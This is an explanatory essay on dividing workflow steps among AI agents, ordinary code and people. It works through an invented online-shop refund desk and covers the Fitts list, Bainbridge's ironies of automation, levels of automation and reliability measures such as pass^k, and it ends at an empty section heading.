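# Dividing Tasks Between Language Model Agents, Ordinary Code and People

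## What is being divided, and among whom?

In human factors, function allocation means deciding which parts of a piece of work people do and which parts machines do. The best-known document on the subject is the Fitts list of 1951, which sets out what people and machines each do better. For most of the decades since, the choice was between a person and a machine that followed fixed rules. Organisations can now also assign work to AI agents, which read ordinary language much as people do and run on servers as other programs do, but make mistakes that look different from those of either.

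They divide a workflow, meaning the ordered steps by which an organisation turns a request into a finished result. An invented example is the refund desk of an online shop, where six steps follow a customer's message. The desk reads the message, looks up the order, and applies the shop's written policy (say, money back within 30 days of delivery, and after that only for goods that arrived broken). If the customer and the shop disagree about the damage, someone judges the dispute from photographs and the courier's notes. The desk then pays or refuses the refund, and replies to the customer.

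### Three performers

Deterministic code is ordinary software that follows written rules and gives the same output for the same input and state. It can compare a delivery date with today's date a million times without a mistake, but it can fail on inputs nobody foresaw. It may stop because a customer typed the letter O for a zero and the order lookup returned an error. It may also carry on and give a wrong answer, which is worse because nobody is alerted. Suppose the programmer counted the 30 days from dispatch because parcels always used to arrive the next day. The code will then refuse every customer whose parcel sat in customs for a month. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in a script that moves the alarm on a phone. The script costs almost nothing to run but will probably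 break the first time someone words the request differently.

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing its own next steps and calling software tools, such as an order lookup or a payment function. It can interpret a complaint like "the blue one came smashed, second time this year", even without an order number. One typical failure comes from loose instructions, because the agent fills the gaps they leave. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation goes wrong, draws on earlier work to point out that users who give vague instructions also hand over much of the authority to decide how the job is done. The other typical failure is inconsistency. Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint First, Model Second* that a model picks its next words by sampling from a probability distribution. The instruction "check eligibility for a refund" can therefore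 lead to a refund on one run and a request for photographs on another, even when the customer's message is the same, and a small early misreading affects every later step.

People bring context that nobody wrote down. A clerk might remember, for example, that this courier has been crushing boxes all month. An organisation can also hold a clerk to account, which it cannot do with a program. But people are slow, they get tired, and they usually cost more per case than software. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of a span of control from management, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise well. They ask how many agents an expert could oversee before fatigue and errors set in.

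*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes code, models and people in much the same way when it compares them as graders of an agent's work. Grading by code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that doesn't match the expected pattern. Grading by model is flexible, but it can give different results for the same work. Human graders set the standard and are slow and expensive. These are an engineering team's generalisations about grading work rather than doing it, though each performer seems to have much the same strengths and weaknesses in both.

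### Where the agent ends and the code begins

A model by itself only produces text. To look up an order, it needs a harness, the software around a model that supplies its information, runs its tools and enforces its limits. Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, and the United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* argues that institutions should judge the two as a pair. The same report distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, databases and browsers in which the agent acts) and from the platform, the commercial or institutional channel that delivers it.

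The meaning of "harness" is not fully settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the program that runs the model repeatedly, carries out the tool calls it requests and ends the run. The wider sense of "harness", which covers both, is more convenient for discussing how to divide work, but the distinction is real. The model may fail to follow a prompt that forbids refunds above €100, whereas a payment tool that rejects larger sums enforces the limit without relying on the model to follow it. An "agent" in use therefore already divides work between a model and ordinary code.

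"Workflow" also has two senses. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, it means the sequence of steps needed to meet a user's goal, whoever performs them, and this is the sense that matters for allocation. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word only for systems in which predefined code paths direct the model and its tools, and contrasts them with agents, in which the model directs its own process. A workflow in Anthropic's sense can be called a fixed workflow. OpenAI draws the same line around agents, excluding programs that use a model without letting it control the workflow, such as sentiment classifiers.

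At the refund desk, a fixed workflow might call a model twice, first to pull the order number and the complaint out of the message and then to draft the reply, with code doing everything in between. An agent would get the message and a set of tools. It might start by looking up the order or asking for a photograph, or it might read the courier's notes and decide to look up a different order.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*, built a fixed workflow for assigning customs codes. Every product description goes through the same six stages in the same order, with narrow model calls inside them. They fixed the order because the tariff is already organised into chapters, headings and subheadings, so a model doesn't need to work out which steps to take. This removes variation in which steps happen and when, but the model's answer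 at each call can still vary.

In the mixed case, a model writes code and a computer runs it. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict definition of one version. The model runs once, to generate the code, rather than on each transaction. Static code then controls the flow, and any later call to a model is limited to a narrow subtask whose format the developers fixed in advance. The code must pass checks for security, syntax, execution and accuracy before deployment.

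When a customer's case goes through such a system, the performer is, for practical purposes, the code, and it will fail as code fails. If the model that wrote it misunderstood the 30-day rule and the checks missed this, every affected customer gets the same wrong answer until someone repairs it. When an agent instead writes a new program for each request, García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that every execution still requires a model call. Qiu and colleagues say something similar about agents that express each action as a snippet of Python, because the model still chooses what happens next at each turn. Who wrote the code matters less than whether a model makes any choice while the case is running.

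The choices can be narrow or wide. García-Carrasco and colleagues sort steps by the range of outputs they allow. Some steps, like looking up an order, need only a computation or a tool call, not a model. Others need one choice from a list that the system can enumerate, like assigning a complaint to "late", "broken" or "wrong item". A model can still choose the wrong category, but if it makes up a new one, the software registers a failure immediately. The remaining steps, like writing the reply, need open-ended text.

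### Four questions in one

"Who should do this step?" is usually four questions in one: who can do it, who is allowed to do it, who checks it, and who is accountable if it goes wrong.

*Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on the design of AI systems, puts ability, authority and responsibility in order. A performer should have authority only over tasks it is able to do, and should be responsible only for tasks it has authority to do. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An agent that can call the payment function does not necessarily have authority to call it. The paper's own example is a hammer, whose ability to injure a person does not give it authority to do so.

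Tasks can also be divided so that one party checks another's work, as accountants have long known. The University of Edinburgh's *Segregation of Duties* says that no one person should initiate a transaction, approve it, record it, reconcile the balances and handle the assets. Any competent clerk could do all of these, but separating them reduces errors and means that fraud takes two people. Where an office cannot separate them, the university requires a detailed supervisory review instead. An agent that reads the complaint, approves the claim and sends the money combines several of these duties. Adding another copy of the same model as approver may not help much, since the copies could well miss the same errors.

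The sources differ somewhat on who is responsible for the outcome. Tomašev and colleagues hold that delegation not only splits up a task but also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and in their framework the recipient may be an AI. *Meaningful human control* treats responsibility as a quality only humans have, so whatever a system does must be traceable to designers, operators, users or managers. The second view is easier to apply to a refund desk, because nobody can discipline an agent and a customer with a complaint will pursue the shop.

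The person named as responsible for a step may have little influence on its outcome. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which studies control-room operators, separates role responsibility (the duties for which others hold a person accountable) from causal responsibility (what the person actually contributed to the outcome). The law may hold an operator fully responsible for a result that the automation largely determined. A supervisor at the refund desk who clicks "approve" on several hundred recommendations a day is in roughly this position. She is authorized to do the step, nominally checks it, and is accountable for it, but it is doubtful that she could do it in the seconds available.

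### How big is a step?

OpenAI offers refund approval as an example of a decision that needs nuanced judgement and so suits an agent. Anthropic, writing about customer support, mentions issuing refunds as an action that software can handle programmatically. These views are compatible, because OpenAI is describing the judgement and Anthropic the payment. "Handle refunds" covers both, so it is too coarse a unit to allocate. A team that assigns the whole task to an agent because it reads email well also gives it access to the shop's money.

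Tomašev and colleagues observe that whoever receives a coarse-grained objective may have to break it down further, so assigning work in coarse units still leaves allocation to be done. An agent told to handle refunds, for example, will decide for itself which cases policy settles and which need judgement.

Dividing work into finer units can add hand-offs and checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which production is a sequence of steps and a firm chooses how to group them. Each boundary between two workers' jobs requires a hand-off of half-finished work. A person must verify the output of an isolated AI step, but in a run of consecutive AI steps the person verifies only the last output. Checking a run of three steps therefore takes about as much work as checking one, though the run of three is more likely to contain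 an error. If a person takes back the middle step, the run splits in two and needs a second check.

Six steps in a row have five boundaries between them. Cutting each step into four gives 24 pieces and 23 boundaries, any of which may become a handover where a detail is lost, such as the customer's remark that this is the second breakage. Engineers face the same problem inside the harness. Qiu and colleagues describe combining small operations into a single tool for return requests, so that the model makes one decision instead of several.

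It is reasonable to divide a task where the answer to one of the four questions changes. Finding the order number and working out what the customer wants are different skills, but the same performer can do both under the same permission, and one check covers both, so "read the message" stays whole. Applying the policy means comparing dates, while judging disputed damage means weighing a blurred photograph against a courier's word. The shop may well want different performers and checks for these two steps, even though they may look like a single decision to the customer. Another shop could divide the work differently.

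### Keeping an agent to what it does well

Capability-based scoping limits an agent to tasks that tests or experience have shown it performs well enough. A precedent in automated driving is the operational design domain, the set of conditions (types of road, weather, other road users) under which a driving system is designed to function. *Meaningful human control* notes that a human driver is responsible outside those conditions. At the refund desk, the agent might under this policy read messages and draft replies, while code looks up orders, applies the date rules and pays refunds, and people judge disputes. This cautious arrangement is consistent with the simple, controllable designs that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, describe in deployed systems.

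The policy decides who may do a step by asking who can do it. It also encourages the organisation to count errors at the agent's own steps, which will fall almost by definition once the agent stops attempting the hard ones. But the shop cares about wrong refunds, wrong refusals and customers who give up, wherever in the six steps they arise. If the agent no longer handles disputes, somebody still has to notice that a message contains one, pass it on with the photographs attached, and judge it at the end of a day spent on nothing but disputes. The central question is whether limiting an agent to what it does well reduces failures across the whole system, or just replaces the agent's wrong refunds with a clerk's wrong refusals.

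## Should each task go to whoever does it better?

Capability-based scoping is a recent form of an older rule that gives each task to whoever does it better. Human-factors researchers have argued over that rule since 1951. They were writing about radar screens, chemical plants and cockpits, so their work doesn't show whether a shop should let an agent judge a broken vase. But their objections mostly concern what happens to the rest of the work when a machine takes over part of it, which is also a problem at a refund desk.

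### The list of 1951

The rule comes from a plan for air traffic control. The American psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), which he and nine co-authors wrote for the Air Navigation Development Board. They wanted a general answer to the question of how a future control system should divide responsibility between people and machines, and in one chapter they listed what each seemed to do better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its eleven statements. In shortened form they are:

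| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Keeping a great deal of information for years and recalling the right fact when it matters | Deduction, including calculation |
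| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

An air traffic controller detects a faint sound when picking a pilot's voice out of static, and improvises when finding a way to land two aircraft after a runway closes. A machine, by contrast, can calculate arrival times all day without the lapses of attention a person would have.

The list is also known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, it means automating whatever machines do better and leaving everything else to the operator. Fitts and his colleagues were more careful. Their headings compare people with "present-day machines", and they wrote that any such list needed a hedge because "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They also recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter. By 1962 Fitts was calling the effort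 "trivial and somewhat misleading". Even so, de Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions which found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

The literal rule gives each step of a workflow to whoever makes fewer errors at it. Suppose that at each step a clerk errs in a share *h* of cases and a machine in a share *m*. Under the rule, the expected number of errors per case is the sum of min(*h*, *m*) over all the steps. No other division gives fewer expected errors, provided that *h* and *m* at each step stay the same no matter who performs the other steps. If a clerk's error rate on disputes depends on whether she also handles ordinary claims, the rule can pick the wrong division. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad, and it gives no guidance where both performers are equally good or where neither is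 any good, as may be the case with a blurred photograph of a cracked plate.

### One task, four stages

A designer who follows the list gives each whole task to one performer. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead divide a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

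Engineers often express the degree of automation on a ten-point scale that goes back to work by Sheridan in the 1970s. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) includes a version of it. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the machine carries it out. At level 7 the machine acts and then reports what it did, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

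The six steps of the refund desk fit the four stages a little untidily, because several of them span two stages. One possible arrangement is this:

| Step | Stage | Who does it, and how automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message | Acquisition, and analysis of what the customer wants | Agent, automatically |
| Look up the order | Acquisition | Code, automatically |
| Apply the policy | Analysis (counting the days) and decision | Code, automatically where the dates settle the case |
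| Judge disputed damage | Analysis and decision | Agent sets out the evidence; a clerk decides |
| Pay or refuse | Implementation | Code; large sums wait for a clerk's approval |
| Reply | Implementation | Agent drafts; a clerk approves letters about disputes |

Nobody would arrive at the row on disputed damage by using the 1951 list. The agent compares the photographs with the courier's notes and sets out where they conflict, so analysis is highly automated, while the decision stays manual. The shop can divide the work this way even though there is no single answer to who is better at disputes.

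Parasuraman and colleagues would judge such an arrangement first by its effects on human performance, and then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its mistakes. They put human performance first because automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work. On this point, they already accept much of what the list's critics say.

The levels have a weakness of their own, because they describe what the machine does and only imply what the person does. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, observe that someone too busy to question a machine's suggestions may in effect treat them as orders. The supervisor who approves several hundred refunds a day is at level 5 on the scale but probably near level 7 in practice. The reverse also happens, when people constantly override a machine that is highly automatic on paper.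 Dekker and Woods add that the scale leaves open how a person should decide when to step in or change levels.

### What any division has to satisfy

Feigh and Pritchett reviewed the problems that researchers had reported with earlier allocations, many of them in aviation. They used these problems to derive five requirements that any acceptable allocation should meet, but did not try to find the best one.

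Each performer must be able to carry out every function it receives, which roughly turns the old comparison of abilities into a minimum standard. It must also be able to handle all its functions together under realistic conditions. Automation can lower the average workload but make the peaks worse. An autopilot may leave a crew with little to do for hours. Then a controller changes the route, and the crew must reprogram the autopilot while answering the controller and looking for new charts. A clerk who handles only disputes could be similarly overloaded the morning after a courier's lorry overturns.

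Dividing a job also creates coordination work, which must be manageable. Feigh and Pritchett distinguish taskwork, which the job requires no matter who does it, from teamwork, which arises because several performers share the job. When an agent passes a dispute to a clerk, someone has to write a handover note and someone has to read it, which nobody had to do when the clerk did everything.

The division should also suit how the work unfolds over time. In some aircraft the pilot can control pitch by hand while the automation controls the throttle, but when the automation changes speed, the pitch changes too and the pilot has to compensate. The letter and the payment at the refund desk are similarly linked. If an agent drafts "your money is on its way" before the payment code rejects the sum, the customer is left with a false promise even though the agent did its own step competently.

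Finally, Feigh and Pritchett want designers to choose the division deliberately, before building technology that is expensive to change. They contrast this with "leftover" allocation, in which designers automate whatever the technology permits and leave the rest to people.

These requirements are more useful for rejecting a bad division than for choosing between two tolerable ones. They are also hard to check on paper because, as Feigh and Pritchett acknowledge, many of the relevant problems appear only in a simulation or in real operation. Still, comparing abilities addresses only the first requirement, and a division can meet the first and fail the other four.

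### Can people and machines be compared at all?

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan attacked the list in 1963. He thought the facts in every version of it were correct, but he objected to comparing people with machines at all. As de Winter and Dodou reconstruct this line of criticism, anyone who makes the comparison must describe both in the same terms, which in practice are the machine's. Once someone has described a human function in mechanical terms, an engineer can generally build a machine that performs it more efficiently. On this argument, people lose every comparison that a designer can state precisely, and a designer who applies the method consistently will end up removing people from the system. Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary, so designers should ask how the two can work together.

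Fitts had noticed much the same difficulty a year earlier. He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could presumably build a device to do it, so if engineers can't build one, that only shows a gap in psychology.

De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 report never described people purely as machines. Half of its human column (improvisation, induction and judgement) lists abilities that nobody at the time could describe in mechanical terms, and its foreword warned against relying only on a machine model of human behaviour. This reply seems right about 1951, but it is less secure now because it depends on there being abilities that machines lack.

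Language models also undermine an assumption both sides shared, that a machine can do a task only after someone has described it exactly. Nobody has written down how a clerk understands "the blue one came smashed, second time this year", but models trained on examples can interpret the sentence.

Jordan's step from comparison to replacement is also weak because an employer can compare the two and still keep the person. A shop might find that an agent judges photographs more accurately than its clerks do but keep a clerk on disputes, perhaps because it wants somebody it can hold to account. Jordan's remaining suggestion, that two performers who make different mistakes may do better together than the better one does alone, is plausible. It has to be tested case by case, though, using the sort of comparison he distrusted.

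### The work that is left over

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made a more practical criticism in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that process plant designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him still leave him the tasks they cannot think how to automate. His job becomes an arbitrary collection of leftovers, often with little support, and he must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

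Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing back and forth around the target. Operators who have spent a long time only watching may have become inexperienced again, and they usually have to act when something unusual has gone wrong and the process demands more skill than normal. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute because this knowledge develops through use. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

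The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to intervene at once doesn't have time to do this.

Watching is no easier. Vigilance studies cited by Bainbridge found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an alert operator has no good basis for overruling the computer if the company installed it because its decisions are better than his.

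She therefore agreed with earlier writers that assigning people and machines the tasks they do best was "no longer sufficient". That approach ignores how the two fit together and how to maintain the operator's skills and motivation.

De Winter and Dodou answer that the 1951 report had anticipated most of this. It urged "great caution" about assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over from them. It also noted that pilots who rely too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand, and it recommended giving operators active roles. This is a fair correction to the history but a weaker defence of the list, because those passages are in the surrounding text, and a designer who works through only the eleven statements will not see them. De Winter and Dodou concede that the list does not model these effects.

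Bainbridge's argument probably applies only in part to a refund desk. She was writing about processes that go wrong in seconds or minutes, and she remarks that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A dispute over a vase can wait a few hours, so a clerk mostly avoids the difficulty of taking over a running process. But the clerk probably still loses practice, because clerks learn what ordinary breakage looks like from ordinary claims, and under capability-based scoping they stop seeing those claims.

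In an invented example, a shop's clerk decides 5 in 100 disputes wrongly before anything is automated, and an agent decides 7 in 100 wrongly. The shop therefore gives disputes to the clerk and ordinary claims to code. After a year of handling only disputes, the clerk decides 8 in 100 wrongly, so the arrangement itself has made the original comparison out of date. The shop could give the disputes to the agent or give the clerk some ordinary claims back, and the 1951 list doesn't help with that choice. Experiments would be needed to show whether clerks' skills really decline that much.

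Bainbridge would probably start by giving some work back to people. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. She thought the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Someone who assigns each task to whoever does it better would call the manual control wasteful.

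Some versions of the Fitts list credited people with "graceful degradation", meaning that their performance declines gradually under strain instead of collapsing. Bainbridge warned designers not to copy this in computers, because automatic systems should fail obviously so that somebody notices. This was one of her smaller points, but it has become more important since, because an agent can fail less obviously than code that stops with an error message. For example, it might look up the wrong order and then write the customer a courteous, well-argued refusal.

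### A machine changes the work around it

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the question in this section's title. They argue that lists like Fitts's assume a machine can take over one of a person's tasks and leave the others unchanged. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth, a name that Sarter and colleagues introduced in 1997. In Dekker and Woods's view, the important effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They also deny that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, since using a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people around it. They think developers should instead ask about people and computers, "How do we make them get along together?"

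*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) later restated the point more exactly, saying that substitution works only where the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. One bulb can replace another because the lamp does not adjust to it, but clerks do adjust to a new colleague or program, so the error rates in the formula above may change.

Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart bypass operations. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to set up its display before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and assigned certain channels to a particular window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it each time. A designer comparing people and machines function by function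 would not have listed this task, because it did not exist before the new equipment.

Designers can also overlook work that people already do. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as designers imagine it from work as people actually do it, and argue that most systems function because people fill the gap between the two. Suppose a shop clerk has always merged the claims when a husband and wife write separately about the same parcel, although no job description mentions this. If an agent takes over reading the messages, nobody may merge the claims any longer, and the shop may pay twice.

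The 1999 experiment by Dekker and Woods gives the argument some evidence from air traffic control, the field where the list began. Planners had proposed letting aircraft choose their own routes, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. A reader of the 1951 list might well approve, since machines would do the routine work and leave the judgement to people. The proposed system did not exist yet, so Dekker and Woods taught its rules to working controllers, pilots and dispatchers and asked them to resolve simulated incidents together. Incidents in the series of studies included communication failures and loss of cabin pressure.

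The controllers faced a dilemma. If they intervened early, they could hardly justify taking back authority from the pilots, and they added to their own workload. If they waited for better evidence, they had to take over when the situation was already getting worse. Having a computer flag exceptions only moves the dilemma to the choice of alarm threshold, and the alarm typically comes too early or too late. One experiment on an imagined system is modest evidence, but the difficulty doesn't seem limited to aircraft. A supervisor deciding whether to take over a customer's conversation from an agent can't tell much from the first message, and by the fourth the customer may already be furious.

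This criticism is partly right. There is good evidence that adding a new performer changes the others' work, so a division based on abilities measured beforehand may be wrong afterwards. But it does not follow that "who does what" is the wrong question. Somebody must still decide which program can call the payment function, however well the agent and the clerks work together. Because automation changes the work, there is good reason to ask the question again six months later.

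### The defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou defend the list partly by changing its purpose. They treat it as a scientific theory that aims to explain or predict which functions designers automate, and they say explicitly that in this role it is not meant to guide engineering decisions. They then assess it by six criteria from the cognitive sciences: plausibility, explanatory adequacy, interpretability, simplicity, descriptive adequacy and generalisability.

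De Winter and Dodou's case for the 1951 list is strongest on its simplicity and how well it describes practice. Anyone can understand the list, and for decades it matched what designers did. In most systems, machines took over data collection and routine control while people kept diagnosis, planning and decisions. More detailed models tend to be more precise but apply to fewer situations. De Winter and Dodou's example is a model that times the messages a car shows its driver, using estimates of workload based on the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road. They doubt that its calculations would hold outside the laboratory. They argue that the 1951 list captures the most important regularity of automation, which is that designers automate a function when a machine does it better than a person and otherwise have no reason to.

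All of this could be true and still give a refund desk no reason to follow the list. A prediction that shops will automate whatever machines do better can be correct even if every one of those shops is making the mistake that Bainbridge described.

Their case against the critics is more useful. Theories of complementarity, they say, do not help a designer decide whether to automate a given function, and are hard to test. They report that Gavan Lintern made a similar complaint, arguing that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon a concrete interest in function allocation. They also cite Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the four-stage model, who pointed out that nobody had yet worked out in useful terms what human-machine cooperation means.

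The complaint is fair to the advice to make people and machines "get along", because that advice would give the engineer who sets up the harness nothing to configure. It is less fair to Bainbridge, who suggests periods of manual control, which a manager could schedule. Hollnagel and Dekker fall in between. They recommend asking workers what obstacles the organisation puts in their way and what is the stupidest thing it asks them to do. The answers could well improve an existing division of tasks, but an organisation that has not yet divided its tasks has nobody to ask.

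Comparing abilities therefore has a narrower use than it had under the literal rule. It can show that a performer is unfit for a step, but to assign the step, an organization also has to consider what work the other performers would be left with, whether they could still do that work after a year, and what new coordination the handover would require. None of these considerations appears in the eleven statements, though a surprising amount of this material is in the pages around them.

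### The list with language models in it

Jordan reduced the Fitts list to one contrast: people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but have no flexibility. Deterministic code still fits his description of machines. A language model is a machine, but it fits his description of people better, because it can handle a request that nobody foresaw and may handle the same request differently tomorrow. The 1951 list, with one column for people and one for machines, therefore has no good place for it.

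The machine column describes code well but models only partly. Code does repetitive work the same way every time, while a model doesn't tire but is less consistent. Models have come much closer to code at deduction and calculation, since they can now follow long chains of reasoning. Even so, a shop has no reason to let a model count 30 days when a line of code will do it exactly, and an agent can write and run that line itself. Code also responds faster than a model, though speed matters more in controlling an aircraft than in processing a refund. The column's entry on exerting great force applies to neither code nor models.

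The entry on brief storage fits ordinary programs, which can erase a number completely, but not language models. Text that enters a model's working context keeps influencing its output until the harness removes it, so a customer's angry aside in the first message may affect how the model assesses the photographs. As for doing many things at once, a shop can run a thousand copies of an agent, but each copy has no information about the others' cases unless the harness supplies it. Without that information, the husband and wife with one parcel may get two refunds.

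As a general claim about machines, most of the human column no longer holds. De Winter and Dodou noted in 2011 that computers already surpassed people at recognising faces and reading lips under some conditions. According to the 1951 report, nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but machine learning is induction from examples. The ability to improvise nearly defines an agent. At a refund desk, improvising is useful when the order number is missing but unwelcome when the agent can call the payment function.

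Machines and people now each have an advantage in long-term memory. Machines have long been better at storing large amounts of information, and a model can often find the relevant fact in a long file of courier's notes. But it can recall only what was in its training or what the harness supplies. Until somebody writes down that this courier has been crushing boxes all month, the clerk who remembers it still has an advantage.

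Language models also change one of the critics' arguments. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a conventional program as a finite automaton, a device with a fixed set of inputs, internal states and outputs, and rules that link them. A person who uses it has to supply an input it recognises, and so has to behave like an automaton too, as callers do when they work through a telephone menu. If the person supplies any other input, the program may fail to recognise it and do nothing, or may misinterpret it and enter a state that nobody anticipated. An agent accepts ordinary sentences, so customers no longer have to limit themselves to a menu's options, and the agent rarely fails to recognise what they enter. It can still misinterpret them, and the mistake is harder to spot when the reply is well written.

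Any updated list would also go out of date quickly. A description of "present-day machines" in 1951 stayed accurate for many years, but a supplier can now replace the model behind an agent from one month to the next. A shop that compares its agent with its clerks has tested one model in one harness, and has to repeat the comparison when either changes.

Judgement is the hardest entry to test, because the word covers both an ability and a role. An agent can weigh a blurred photograph against a courier's word, and in some kinds of dispute it may already do so more accurately than a tired clerk. But if the customer appeals, the shop needs somebody with the standing to reconsider the decision and, on the shop's behalf, defend it or admit it was wrong. An agent does not gain that standing by making fewer errors.

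## How do we find out what an agent can be relied on to do?

Before a shop can compare an agent with a clerk or a program, someone has to measure what the agent can do. Testers usually report an average success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent gets right when it tries each one once. This rate is a poor basis for dividing a workflow because it doesn't show whether the agent would get the same case right again, or which cases it gets wrong. A shop needs to know both to decide what to keep away from the agent.

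### From one step to a whole case

If an agent handles a case in *n* steps and succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the first two steps right with probability *p* × *p*. Each further step multiplies this by *p* again, so the whole case goes right with probability *p*ⁿ. With ten steps and a 98% chance of success at each, that is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Sight Harness* that if the success rates of the steps are multiplied together, ten steps at 95% each would all succeed only about 60% of the time. They built a harness at the telecommunications company ZTE for workflows of more than 200 steps. By the same formula, 200 steps at 98% would all succeed less than 2% of the time. Yet ZTE's agent finished half of its test cases unattended even before the new harness. Over 200 steps, the formula gives that result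 only if each step succeeds about 99.65% of the time. That is possible, but the steps may not have been independent. Wang and colleagues call the formula an intuition about chains of steps, because it ignores correlation between steps and the effort of redoing work.

Different steps often fail on the same cases. A message in a language the agent handles badly can spoil the reading, the policy decision and the reply. Ten steps at 98% would get 98% of cases right overall if they all failed on the same 2%, and 80% if no two failed on the same case, because the ten shares of 2% would add up to 20%. The formula's 82% is therefore close to the worst that ten such steps can do. These figures assume that each step gets 98% right on the inputs it receives in the workflow. A step that scored 98% on tidy test inputs may do worse on the rambling summaries that the previous step produces, and the whole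 chain can then fall below 80%.

Recovery from errors can matter even more. Suppose a check catches every failed step and allows one fresh attempt, which again succeeds 98% of the time. A step then fails both times in only 0.04% of cases, and a run of ten steps succeeds about 99.6% of the time. But if the agent fails on a particular case every time, retrying costs money and doesn't help.

### Two agents that score 90%

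Suppose two agents at the refund desk both score 90% on the shop's test. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of handling any message correctly, whatever the message says. The other handles every message correctly except those about gifts, where the person complaining is not the person who paid. It gets all of those wrong, and they make up one message in ten.

Running each task several times shows whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or consistently on the same ones. Pass^k, a measure introduced in 2024 with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds at a given task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, the chance for that task is *p* to the power *k*. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of about 43%, since 0.9⁸ is about 0.43. An agent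 that always fails the 10% of tasks that involve gifts, and always passes the rest, has a pass^8 of 90%. These are the lowest and highest pass^8 scores possible for an agent with an average success rate of 90%.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can run the tests and keep whichever version works. But it makes the erratic agent look more reliable than it is, because that agent reaches 99% with two attempts.

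A refund desk rarely gets the same message eight times. With eight customers picked at random, each agent has a 43% chance of serving all of them correctly. The difference between the agents helps only if the shop can recognise a gift before the agent starts work. If the order record has a gift flag, code can send those 100 messages out of every 1,000 to a clerk, and the agent that fails only on gifts handles the other 900 without a mistake. Taking any 100 messages away from the erratic agent still leaves about 90 errors in the other 900.

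Recognition will usually be imperfect. Suppose many buyers forget to tick the gift box and others tick it by accident, so the filter catches 80 of the 100 gifts and also diverts 45 ordinary purchases. The clerk gets 125 messages. The agent gets the other 875 and handles 20 of them wrongly, an error rate of 2.3%. That is much lower than 10%, but the shop can't call the agent's remaining work safe without knowing how accurate the filter is.

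The erratic agent needs a different remedy. Running it three times and taking the majority answer would raise its accuracy from 90% to about 97%, provided its mistakes on the three runs are unrelated. Repeated runs would not fix the errors on gifts. Capability-based scoping therefore relies on the empirical assumption that an agent's failures are concentrated in kinds of case that somebody can recognise in advance.

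### What happens when agents repeat a task

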